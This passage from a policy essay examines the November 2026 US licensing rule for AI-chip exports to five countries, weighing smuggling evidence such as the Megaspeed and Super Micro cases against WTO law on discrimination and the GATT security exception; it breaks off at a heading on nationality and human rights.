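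Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that President Lula's government was assessing the effects of the US restriction on chip imports. The restriction could affect the government's plan for a national supercomputer, which Queiroz describes as costing about one billion reais and possibly needing thousands of AI chips. Brazil's government would have to ask Washington for permission to buy them, while an American company building a data centre in Brazil with the help of Brazilian tax incentives would not.

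These are mild responses to an accusation that a country is an unusually likely route for smuggling. Each government wants licences for its companies, so it has a reason to avoid quarrelling with the agency that issues them. Malaysia's case is the most awkward for Washington. Malaysia had introduced its own permit for re-exporting American chips and promised cooperation in a trade agreement, but BIS named it a little over a year later. The new controls may have failed, or Malaysia may not have been enforcing them. If so, officials could have said which, and given other governments some idea of what works.

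### Tiers, deals and named countries compared

The present system restricts fewer countries than the Framework did, and by that measure it discriminates less. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India, Israel, Kenya and Uruguay can again buy AI chips without a licence, and well over a hundred countries no longer face a cap that most of them had done nothing to deserve. The present system compares less favourably in how Washington treats the countries it does restrict.

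| | Published tiers | Bilateral deals | Named countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Fixed numbers to the end of 2027, abandoned after four months | Depends on each negotiation | Clear for now, but Commerce can add countries |
| Stated reasons | Two general criteria | Security mixed with investment and alliance | Risk of diversion, without evidence for each country |
| Chance of review | Public comments and a planned annual review of allocations | Renegotiation | Public comments until 19 January 2027 |
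| Bargaining over unrelated matters | Limited, except over undefined "assurances" | Extensive | Possible over licences and over the list itself |

On paper, the Framework was the most predictable approach. BIS had published every threshold, so a Malaysian developer could calculate how many chips it might get in 2027. But the rule lasted only four months, which gave companies little basis for planning. The Gulf deals were no more predictable, since Humain waited six months between Nvidia's announcement and a licence. A company in one of the five countries knows that it needs permission, but a company in the Philippines or Mexico has to guess whether its country will be next.

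None of the three does well at giving reasons. The new rule is slightly better than the tiers because it rests on a single ground, diversion, which is clearly about risk, while the tiers mixed diversion with a vague test of each country's "ecosystem". The Philippines or Mexico could in theory show that their chips are not being diverted, but that is hard to do if nobody will tell them what happened. BIS may be relying on ongoing investigations or secret intelligence, but it could explain how it compared countries without revealing either.

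Anyone can send BIS comments on the November rule, as they could on the Framework, but in both cases BIS issued the rule before taking comments. The Framework would at least have required four departments to review the allocations every year. BIS's summary of the new rule provides for adding countries and for punishing those that tolerate evasion, but gives no condition under which one of the five could leave. A government with a bilateral deal has a better chance of changing its terms, because it has somebody to negotiate with. That advantage comes more from power than from procedure, and it will be greatest for the governments with the most money.

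Discretion does the most damage when it opens chip access to unrelated bargaining. A government can check whether it meets the condition in a published rule, but in a deal it can only ask what the other side wants, which may be tariffs, investment or help in a war. The November rule falls somewhere between the two. Licences for the five depend on officials' judgement, and Reuters noted that Washington released the rule shortly before Trump travelled to Asia to meet Xi Jinping. The timing may have been a coincidence, but a list that one minister can lengthen is an obvious bargaining tool.

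Discretion lets officials be lenient in individual cases, which a fixed rule does not. An official who can approve any application can let a Brazilian research laboratory buy chips that a broad category would otherwise deny it, which the Framework's caps might not have allowed. Whether that happens depends on how BIS decides applications from the five countries, and in early December 2026 the rule had been in force for less than three weeks. If most honest buyers get their chips quickly, the list will have been an inconvenience with a plausible purpose. If licences go mainly to companies whose governments have offered something in return, the list will have recreated the second-tier status that BIS criticised in 2025, for fewer countries and with less explanation.

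## Does the risk of diversion and misuse justify rules based on country?

When BIS began requiring licences for chip exports to five countries in November 2026, it said that chips sent there were unusually likely to reach buyers barred from having them. If that is true, it justifies unequal treatment better than a government's standing with the United States does. But diversion is only one of the dangers that officials cite, and some of these depend much less on the buyer's country than others.

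### Where each danger comes from

In a typical diversion case, someone buys chips lawfully in Malaysia and ships them to Shanghai. The demand comes from China, but Malaysia is partly responsible if smugglers choose it because its customs officers rarely open crates or its courts rarely punish false declarations. Smugglers may also choose it because it has a busy port, or so many new data centres that a huge order looks normal. A government can fix lax customs, but it can hardly be expected to close its port to prevent smuggling.

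Good customs enforcement would not stop a Chinese company from using chips remotely, because the chips never leave the building. The risk comes from the customer, so the remote-access control applies in every country.

To steal a model's weights, a thief has to get into the servers that hold them, by hacking or with an employee's help. The security of the building and the vetting of its staff therefore matter more than the country it is in, unless the host government might order the operator to hand over the weights. In 2025, BIS cited theft as a reason for controlling weights, but it dropped that control in November 2026.

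A country rule is easiest to justify when the country's own government would misuse the chips, because vetting companies one by one does little good if the state can take chips from any of them. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and BIS named similar dangers in its November rule, including disinformation. A country rule fits North Korea or Russia well, but it works badly against criminals and terrorists, who live in every country, including the United States.

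BIS has not accused Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand of planning to misuse chips, so the case for restricting their access depends almost entirely on evidence about diversion.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has an exact count of the AI chips smuggled into China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in during 2024, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They extrapolated from cases reported by journalists, using a model that allowed for errors in the reporting. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but they considered the sellers' figures unreliable.

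The research group Epoch AI produced a larger estimate for a longer period. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (a measure that counts a newer, faster chip as several H100s), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch reached this figure from two directions:

- It added up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for false or exaggerated claims and raised it for cases that nobody had discovered. This gave a median of about 530,000.
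- It multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the likely number of chips each sold, which gave about 700,000.

The first method's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the real share were half, the estimate would fall by about half. The second method borrows many of its assumptions from Grunewald and Fist, so the similarity between the Epoch and CNAS estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks.

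Two cases, one concerning the American server maker Super Micro and the other the Singapore company Megaspeed, also account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions on Epoch's list. The exact total is unreliable, but large-scale smuggling still seems very likely because Epoch's evidence from sellers inside China doesn't depend on either case.

For a country rule, the total matters less than the share of each country's chips that is diverted. The most useful evidence on this concerns Malaysia. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch analysis, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, since selling these chips is legal in China and a smuggler has more reason to deceive customs officers in Malaysia.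 Normal recording practices could also explain part of it. Customs services usually record imports by country of origin and exports by known destination, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's.

Malaysia's own seizures also suggest a real problem. In June 2026 its customs service found 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, worth about US$13 million and declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) gives the value in Singapore dollars). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a similar case in October. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia. But seizures are hard to use as evidence for ranking a country, because a government that inspects more cargo will find more smuggling.

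### What prosecutors allege

BIS calls the criminal case against three Super Micro executives the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed most of them on to China. According to Epoch, prosecutors specifically allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, all in April and May 2025.

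Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, identifies the reported recipient as OBON, a Bangkok firm. He calculates that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. Anyone who asked where OBON planned to install the servers might have become suspicious.

Most of these allegations remain unproven. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, an Nvidia partner, of running a smuggling operation, and he has pleaded not guilty. Epoch cites a plea deal for only one case on its list, involving the Texas company Hao Global and 1,776 chips.

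The cases support a closer look at Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but they don't obviously support BIS's list as a whole. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, in six months. India is not on the list, but Brazil is, despite having no published case of diversion. The United States is also part of the diversion route, since Super Micro is a California company.

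### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power, and much of its business was legal under the rules of the time. Grunewald reports that it installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The more serious allegation is that some of its chips went to China.

From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. BIS had already found chips in boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024, according to the Korean news site iNews24, which cites the *Financial Times*. Ang reports that officials who raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary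 in 2026 found server racks without chips.

Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling and says it is cooperating with American inspections. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not published a count for those warehouses. McGuire (2026) complains in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, did not tell senators in December 2026 how many chips Megaspeed had received. The evidence justifies an investigation, but it does not establish that 50,000 chips went to China.

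How Megaspeed qualified to buy the chips is clearer and matters more for country rules. About three weeks after BIS introduced the headquarters test in October 2023, McGuire writes, a holding company owned by a Megaspeed executive transferred the business to a new Singapore company. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Because it was formally a Singaporean company, its suppliers could still ship it billions of dollars of chips without a licence.

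According to iNews24, Nvidia asked large buyers for three years of company records and proof that most of their executives and owners were not Chinese nationals. But a buyer can change its nationality on paper much more easily than it can acquire real customers, and Megaspeed's finances were a better warning sign than its address.

A defender of country rules can argue instead that if BIS had required licences for Singapore and Malaysia in 2023, an official would have seen Megaspeed's orders before the chips left the factory. This is probably the strongest argument for the November rule. It supports using a country's record to decide where officials look first, but gives much less support to a cap or refusal that applies regardless of what they find.

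The Megaspeed case also shows a problem that no list of foreign countries can fix. One of Megaspeed's main suppliers was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on BIS's blacklist. McGuire explains that companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because US controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

### Too few inspectors

BIS sends officers abroad to check that buyers are using chips where and how they promised. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist counted six such officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were worth about 13 times BIS's total annual budget of $191 million.

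The agency's 2026 budget request would have raised the number of export control officers abroad to 30, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025), which notes that dozens of countries had none assigned to them. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027* reports that the agency sought 40 more in its next request.

This shortage is a practical argument for country rules. If six people cannot visit every suspicious warehouse in Asia, they can at least concentrate on the places with the most cases. But licensing also takes staff, because a BIS official must now review every honest order from a Malaysian hospital or bank. The shortage also stems from Washington's budget, so a Malaysian company cannot fix it by improving its own records.

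### A thousand orders

Suppose BIS receives 1,000 equal-sized orders from one country, 50 from buyers who will divert their chips and 950 from honest buyers. BIS could approve every order, refuse every order, or check each buyer with a method that catches 80% of the diverters and wrongly flags 10% of the honest buyers.

| Policy | Diverted orders stopped | Diverted orders missed | Lawful buyers turned away |
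|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Check each company | 40 | 10 | 95 |
| Refuse all | 50 | 0 | 950 |

Refusing everyone stops ten more diversions than the company check but turns away 855 more lawful buyers. It is therefore the better policy only if one diversion does more harm than turning away about 86 lawful buyers. The company check is much easier to justify, because it is better than approving everything if one diversion does more harm than turning away about 2.4 lawful buyers.

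Refusal would be reasonable if even one of the ten missed orders could do terrible and irreversible damage, for instance by supplying a hostile weapons programme that had no other source of chips. The risk also depends on the size of the orders. Ten missed orders of eight chips each would add 80 chips to the hundreds of thousands that smugglers had probably moved already, while ten orders of 5,000 would add 50,000, as many as Nvidia failed to find in its Megaspeed audit. This difference is a good reason to be stricter with large orders, and it makes the loss of the Framework's small-order exception harder to defend.

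The case for refusal is also stronger if the check works poorly. If smugglers learned to fool it and it caught only 40% of them, it would miss 30 diversions, and refusal would be justified if each missed diversion did more harm than turning away about 29 lawful buyers. The Megaspeed case is a reason not to assume that checks will work as well as designed.

Two other changes to the example make refusing every order look worse. First, suppose only five of a country's 1,000 orders were bad. The same check would miss one of them, so refusing everyone would be better only if that one order did more harm than turning away nearly 900 lawful buyers. Each country's rate of bad orders therefore matters, and BIS's silence about Brazil's is a serious gap. Second, suppose half the smugglers whom BIS stopped got their chips through another country. Either policy would then prevent only half as much harm,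 and the threshold for refusing everyone in the original example would double to 171.

The United States allows some chip sales to China, which suggests that it does not consider every chip reaching the country a disaster. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the sales policy that the United States relaxed in the winter of 2025–26. That is not far below the 50,000 chips missing from the Megaspeed audit. Comparing the number of chips somewhat understates the missing computing power, because Epoch believes most of the missing chips were newer models, equivalent in total to about 111,000 H100s. Still, a government that approves sales to China case by case will find it hard to argue that one diversion outweighs 86 honest Malaysian orders.

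The November rule requires a licence but does not order officials to refuse it, so it could work like the company check, applied in only five countries. But even waiting for an answer discourages investment, because lenders don't want to pay for a data centre that may never receive its chips. Three days before BIS released the rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to banking executives, about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled.

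BIS could also check companies without starting from a country list. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, which would report to BIS. Grunewald and Fist also propose chips with built-in location verification. BIS could use either measure to catch Malaysian or American smugglers without first judging how risky their country is.

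### Security and American leadership

The rules are meant to protect the U.S. lead in AI as well as to reduce risk, the only purpose this section has considered so far. BIS's mission includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", as quoted in a letter to the agency from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In announcing the Framework, the White House said that the United States should not "offshore" AI and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The chairman of the House committee on China said the November rule would help "protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

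Leadership can mean having the best models, owning the most computing power or selling the most chips. The table sorts some features of the rules by what they do for security and for leadership.

| Feature | What it does for security | What it does for American leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded buildings and chip tracking for validated companies (2025) | Makes theft and diversion harder | Little |
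| Limits on training the most advanced models outside Tier 1 (2025) | Leaves fewer places from which to steal weights | Keeps the best models in the United States and close allies |
| American cloud companies must keep half their AI computing power at home (2025) | Leaves fewer foreign sites to guard | Keeps data centres and investment in the United States |
| Licence for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (2026) | Limits remote use for weapons or espionage | Slows Chinese competitors |
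| No licence for American-owned buyers in the five countries (2026) | Saves checks on companies that US courts can reach | Gives American cloud companies an advantage over foreign rivals |

Most of these features serve both aims to some degree, which makes it easy to defend one aim by citing the other. The best reply to this complaint is that leadership is a form of security. If advanced AI helps countries design weapons and break into networks, the United States is safer with the best models than with the second best. That argument is reasonable for China, but it justifies keeping a Swiss company or a Brazilian supercomputer behind only if Washington regards Switzerland and Brazil as future enemies.

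A country restricted because of diversion should be able to have the restriction removed by improving its customs service, but that won't help if the purpose is to keep the country a generation behind. The lack of any route out of Tier 2, or off the list of five, is easier to understand if leadership was also an aim.

Selling more chips is a third aim, and it often conflicts with the other two. In its press release for the November rule, BIS said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". Every licence requirement makes that a little harder. When officials loosen one rule to help sales and tighten another to reduce risk, a country's rank can depend on which aim they put first at the time.

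### Have the controls worked?

Even a rule with a good purpose is hard to justify if it achieves nothing, because it burdens lawful buyers either way. The main evidence that the controls work is China's shortage of computing power. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips equals about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had only about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In total, the smuggled chips roughly matched the holdings of one American company, xAI.

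Prices also suggest scarcity. In 2024, Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost Chinese buyers little more than legal ones cost in the United States. Epoch now puts black-market prices at up to twice what manufacturers charge, and iNews24 reports that some chips sold for several times the normal price. These figures are too rough to confirm a trend, but buyers would not pay such a premium if the controls were easy to evade.

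But the shortage has not stopped Chinese companies from getting much restricted hardware. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. The think tank FDD (2026) says that orders from Southeast Asia surged while the status of the headquarters test was unclear. After a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026).

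If Grunewald is roughly right, better enforcement could still make a large difference to China. This is a reason to act in Southeast Asia, but only the smuggled part could justify licences by country, since the remote-access control covers the rest.

Critics also argue that the controls create customers for Chinese chipmakers. According to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese companies held 41%. These figures come from a small news site and need some caution, but a shift that large would be hard to dismiss. China also contributed to the shift by restricting imports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the US rules.

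It is less clear that the same thing is happening in third countries. A Malaysian or Brazilian company turned down by Nvidia might want Huawei's chips, but China has few to spare, and its own companies are paying smugglers for American ones. Critics are therefore probably wrong about the next year or two, but they may be right about the longer term, because the countries that Washington ranked low have the most reason to prepare for when China has a surplus to sell.

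### Who has another route?

A government or criminal group that downloads a capable model with published weights does not need the thousands of chips that the developer used to train it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. Chip controls can limit how many copies a group runs and whether it can train a better model, but they do little to stop a small group that needs only one copy, whether that group is in Haiti or Germany.

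Smuggled chips may be helping to produce such models. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, failing to stop one shipment could give people everywhere access to a model, and restricting chip exports to their countries would not remove that access.

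*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) is useful here. It considers whether a developer should publish a powerful model, and argues that withholding one delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. In the paper's mathematical model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, λ, so its expected wait is 1/λ years and the chance that it is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λt). Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain software, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still be without a substitute.

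Commey chose these rates as a starting point and did not measure them. Faster adversaries alone do not justify publishing a model, because publication also helps less capable attackers and cannot be undone.

A country rule on chips could delay honest buyers for longer than it delays the Chinese developers it was written to stop. A large Chinese developer can buy chips from smugglers, rent them abroad through an intermediary or use Huawei's processors. A university in Malaysia will not usually hire a smuggler, and Brazil's government can hardly set up a shell company to equip its national supercomputer. But chips can't be copied for almost nothing, as a model can, so a smuggler who can find 2,000 may not be able to find 100,000. Controls can therefore still hold back the largest projects in China, though they are much less likely to make a small buyer who is determined to evade them wait longer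 than an honest one.

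## Does international law forbid treating states unequally in access to technology?

International law does not generally require states to treat one another equally, even though it regards them as legal equals. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", so Malaysia has the same legal standing as Germany. Whether the United States must sell them H100s on the same terms depends on treaties, mainly trade treaties, and on how broad their national security exceptions are.

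### Equal standing

The UN General Assembly set out the Charter's principle of sovereign equality in more detail in its Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970. Under the declaration, states have equal rights and duties whatever their economic, social or political differences. Each may choose its own political and economic system, and must respect other states' independence and keep its agreements. Malta can therefore make treaties, vote in the General Assembly and claim immunity in foreign courts on the same terms as the United States.

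None of this obliges one state to trade with another. The freedom to choose trading partners is one of the rights that states hold equally, so Malta and the United States may each refuse to sell to the other, although this freedom is worth much less to Malta.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) dealt with this point in 1986, in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The Reagan administration had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and then banned nearly all trade. The court held that these measures did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, and that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. But it also found that the embargo broke a commercial treaty the two countries had signed in 1956. Without that treaty, Nicaragua's equal standing as a state would not have been enough for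 it to win on the embargo.

The 1970 Declaration also forbids a state to use economic pressure to make another give up the exercise of its sovereign rights. A government could argue that the United States does this when it offers chips in return for policy changes, such as the undefined "assurances" in the AI Diffusion Framework. That argument is difficult after *Nicaragua*, because if a near-total embargo was not unlawful intervention, withholding one product during a negotiation probably isn't either.

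### What trade law requires

The most relevant promises are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers. The WTO has 166 members, including the United States, China and all five countries that BIS named in November 2026.

Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) requires most-favoured-nation treatment, which means that every WTO member must get the terms given to the most favoured one. The article covers exports as well as imports, including "all rules and formalities" connected with them. If the United States lets H100 chips go to Germany on a signed certificate, it must in principle let them go to Portugal on the same terms.

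Article XI bars members from banning or restricting exports through quotas, licences or similar measures, with a few exceptions such as food shortages. It allows export taxes. Under Article XIII, a member that restricts exports of a product to one country must place similar restrictions on exports of that product to all other countries.

Members of a free trade agreement are allowed to favour one another, but this would not have helped the United States defend the Framework's tiers. The United States has no such agreement with Germany, which was in Tier 1, and has long had agreements with Israel and Singapore, which were in Tier 2.

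Read literally, these articles seem to rule out most country-based export controls, but hardly any tribunal has applied them to controls imposed for security. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026) traces the first attempt to 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained that the United States required licences for exports to some European countries and not to others. The American delegate replied that Article I did not require uniform formalities for security restrictions. Cuba's delegate thought the members did not need to settle the Article I question, because the security exception overrode that article. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, without deciding whether the licences would have breached Article I if there had been no such exception.

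Jaffe doubts that Article I applies to export controls at all, partly because the United States, the European Union and Japan did not use it when they challenged China's restrictions on rare earth exports. This is weak evidence because China's export quotas limited sales to the whole world, so the complainants had no discrimination between foreign countries to object to. The wording of Article I suggests that it does apply to export controls, and governments may have avoided testing it in security cases.

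There is more case law on Article XI, and one of the main rulings concerned chips. In the 1980s Japan monitored its chip exports to satisfy American complaints that they were sold too cheaply. A GATT panel ruled in 1988 that delays of up to three months in licensing exports to countries other than the United States were an unlawful restriction. In a later case about Indian imports, another panel held that a licence requirement is a restriction if officials are free to refuse the licence. On that reasoning, the licences that BIS now requires for Malaysia and Brazil restrict exports even if it grants every one.

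A third ruling, in a case about Chinese raw materials, is more helpful to the United States. The panel accepted that a government may use licences to carry out a restriction that one of the treaty's exceptions allows, provided the licensing adds no further restriction. Licensing that gives officials undefined discretion to refuse would fail that condition. The United States would therefore have to show that the security exception covers its controls, and perhaps also that BIS decides applications by reasonably definite criteria.

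### The security exception

Under Article XXI(b), nothing in the GATT prevents a member from taking action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fit one of three descriptions:

- it relates to nuclear materials;
- it relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
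- the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The dispute is over who decides whether these conditions are met. If "which it considers" applies to the whole provision, a government can excuse almost any restriction by invoking security. If the phrase applies only to whether the restriction is necessary, a panel can review the other conditions.

No panel ruled on this until 2019. After its conflict with Ukraine began in 2014, Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that it alone could judge its security. In the resulting report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel rejected that claim and then ruled for Russia anyway. Its reasoning gives a test in several steps:

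1. The panel decides for itself whether one of the three descriptions fits. An emergency means something like armed conflict, the threat of it, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes are not enough.
2. The government identifies its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. It may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more specific the government has to be.
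3. The measure must be at least plausible as a way of protecting those interests.
4. If it is plausible, the government alone decides whether it is necessary.

The panel found support for this reading in American records. In July 1947 the US delegation drafting the exception argued over whether each country alone should decide when the exception applied to it. Some delegates wanted to keep American freedom of action, but those who feared that any country could escape its obligations by claiming a security reason won a vote within the delegation.

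An earlier draft of the treaty, from February 1947, would have helped low-ranked countries more. It put the security exceptions and the general ones, such as those for public health, in a single clause, which did not protect measures that caused "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail". The negotiators later split the clause in two and kept that condition only for the general exceptions. Portugal therefore cannot defeat a security defence just by showing that its situation is the same as Germany's. It could use the comparison only as evidence that the American reason is implausible or insincere.

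Later panels have enforced the test. In 2020 a panel found that concern about terrorism did not plausibly explain why Saudi Arabia refused to prosecute a broadcaster for pirating a Qatari network's programmes. In December 2022 the United States lost four cases that China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had brought over its steel and aluminium tariffs. Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* reports that Washington had argued that the world's over-supply of steel was an emergency in international relations. The panels disagreed, and Third World Network reports that the exception therefore did not excuse the tariffs' breach of Article I. That month the United States also lost a case about labelling goods from Hong Kong, in which the panel described an emergency as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states.

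### The American answer

The United States does not accept these rulings. On the day of the steel reports, USTR (2022), the office of the US trade representative, said that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions. The United States then announced that it would appeal, although the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, largely because the United States blocked new appointments. The law firm Wiley explained in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* that this move put the disputes on hold indefinitely, so the United States did not have to change its tariffs.

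The United States has since challenged the rules. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2025) told other WTO members that most-favoured-nation treatment was "unsuitable for this era" and that countries must be able to treat trading partners differently. It also argued that only a government can determine its own security interests and what it considers necessary to protect them. Three days later the Senate Finance Committee (2025) published a letter objecting that the trade representative could not change the American position without Congress, which had written most-favoured-nation treatment into US law.

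In March 2026 the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposed that members adopt a binding interpretation of the exception, under which a panel would only note that a government had invoked it. Members can adopt such an interpretation by a three-quarters majority, but nothing suggests the proposal has one. A ministerial conference in Cameroon that month ended without agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

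The Biden administration had made a similar proposal in December 2024, but it suggested that a country harmed by a security measure bring a "non-violation" claim, a difference that matters to countries like Malaysia (IELP Blog, *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, 2026). The country would not have to prove a breach, only that the measure had deprived it of benefits it could expect from the treaty. It could then seek something in return. This would respect a government's judgement about its security while making it offset part of the harm. It is unclear whether the Trump administration supports the idea.

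The American argument has some merit. No government will obey a trade panel that tells it to supply what it sincerely believes is a dangerous weapon. But the panels had left governments wide discretion, and Russia won its case. The United States lost the steel cases because it described a commercial problem as an emergency, which is the abuse that some of its own delegates had feared in 1947.

### China's complaint over chips

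China asked for formal talks with the United States in December 2022, two months after the first chip controls. The case, DS615, is the only WTO complaint directly about those controls. Jaffe lists its claims, which include breaches of Articles I and XI and of treaties on services, investment and patents. China has amended the complaint several times, most recently on 10 January 2025, three days before the Framework came into force. It has not asked for a panel, so nobody has ruled on the complaint.

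In its original complaint (official Spanish text: WTO, *Estados Unidos*, 2022), China accuses Washington of using export controls that go beyond international agreements to preserve the US technological lead, but does not object to export controls as such. It compares the roughly 2,800 items on the American control list with about 1,800 under those agreements. As evidence of the motive, it cites the US export control statute, under which national security requires leadership in science and technology, and a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

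Those quotations matter because of the rule against relabelling trade interests. They do not settle the case, because a government can also want a lead for military reasons. The United States replied that the controls protect its security and that the WTO cannot review them.

Jaffe considers the outcome a close call and thinks the United States would do better to rely on military supply than on an emergency. This seems right, because it is hard to describe relations as near breakdown when the two countries traded more than half a trillion dollars of goods in 2024 and Washington is now considering selling H200s to China. The link to military supply is easier to show, as Jaffe cites reporting that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips. A panel would still have to decide how broadly to read "indirectly". A chip that a Shanghai company uses to recommend videos does not supply an army,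 but BIS would answer that it cannot reliably tell such a company from a military supplier.

### A cap on Portugal

No country brought a case against the Framework's tiers, and BIS soon backed away from them, which removed the reason to bring one. Suppose BIS had enforced them and Portugal had complained, through the European Union, about its cap of about 50,000 H100s.

Showing a breach would have been fairly easy. Portugal's cap was a limit on quantity, which GATT Article XI forbids. Article XIII requires restrictions to apply similarly to all countries, and Germany had no cap. The certificate available to German buyers was an advantage that Article I would extend to Portugal. Both countries wanted the same chip, so the products were indisputably alike.

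The United States would then have needed the security exception. It had no emergency in its relations with Portugal, a NATO ally, but it could have pointed to tension with China, since the text does not require the emergency to involve the country whose trade suffers. The panel in the Russian case did not have to settle this point because the complaining country was itself in the conflict. American relations with China would still have had to be bad enough to count as an emergency, which is doubtful for the reasons given above.

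BIS would then have had to rely on the part of the exception that covers military supply, arguing that chips sent to Portugal might be diverted to China's armed forces. The Russia panel suggested that "relating to" in this part requires a close and genuine relationship between the measure and its aim. A panel would probably have asked why the danger began only above 50,000 chips, and why it did not arise in Germany, which belongs to the same single market. It might also have asked about the Framework's other aims, since a limit meant to keep frontier training in a few countries has little to do with supplying an army, unless any advance in AI anywhere is a military matter. Czechoslovakia objected to that kind of reasoning in 1949, when it warned that practically everything could count as war potential.

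The United States would probably have lost on the existing test, though a cautious panel could have accepted a loose connection. The November 2026 licences for five countries are easier to defend, because they are based only on diversion and allow harmless sales. But a panel would expect the United States to explain fairly precisely what danger each country poses, which BIS has not yet done. Article XXI(a) lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its security, so the panel might have to judge the explanation without seeing the intelligence behind it.

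Article I would not help everyone whom the November rule disadvantages, because it covers only discrimination between destination countries. The German owner of a data centre in Malaysia could not use it to challenge the exemption for American-owned buyers there. The owner would have to rely on treaties on services or investment, where its case would be less certain.

### Nationality and human rights

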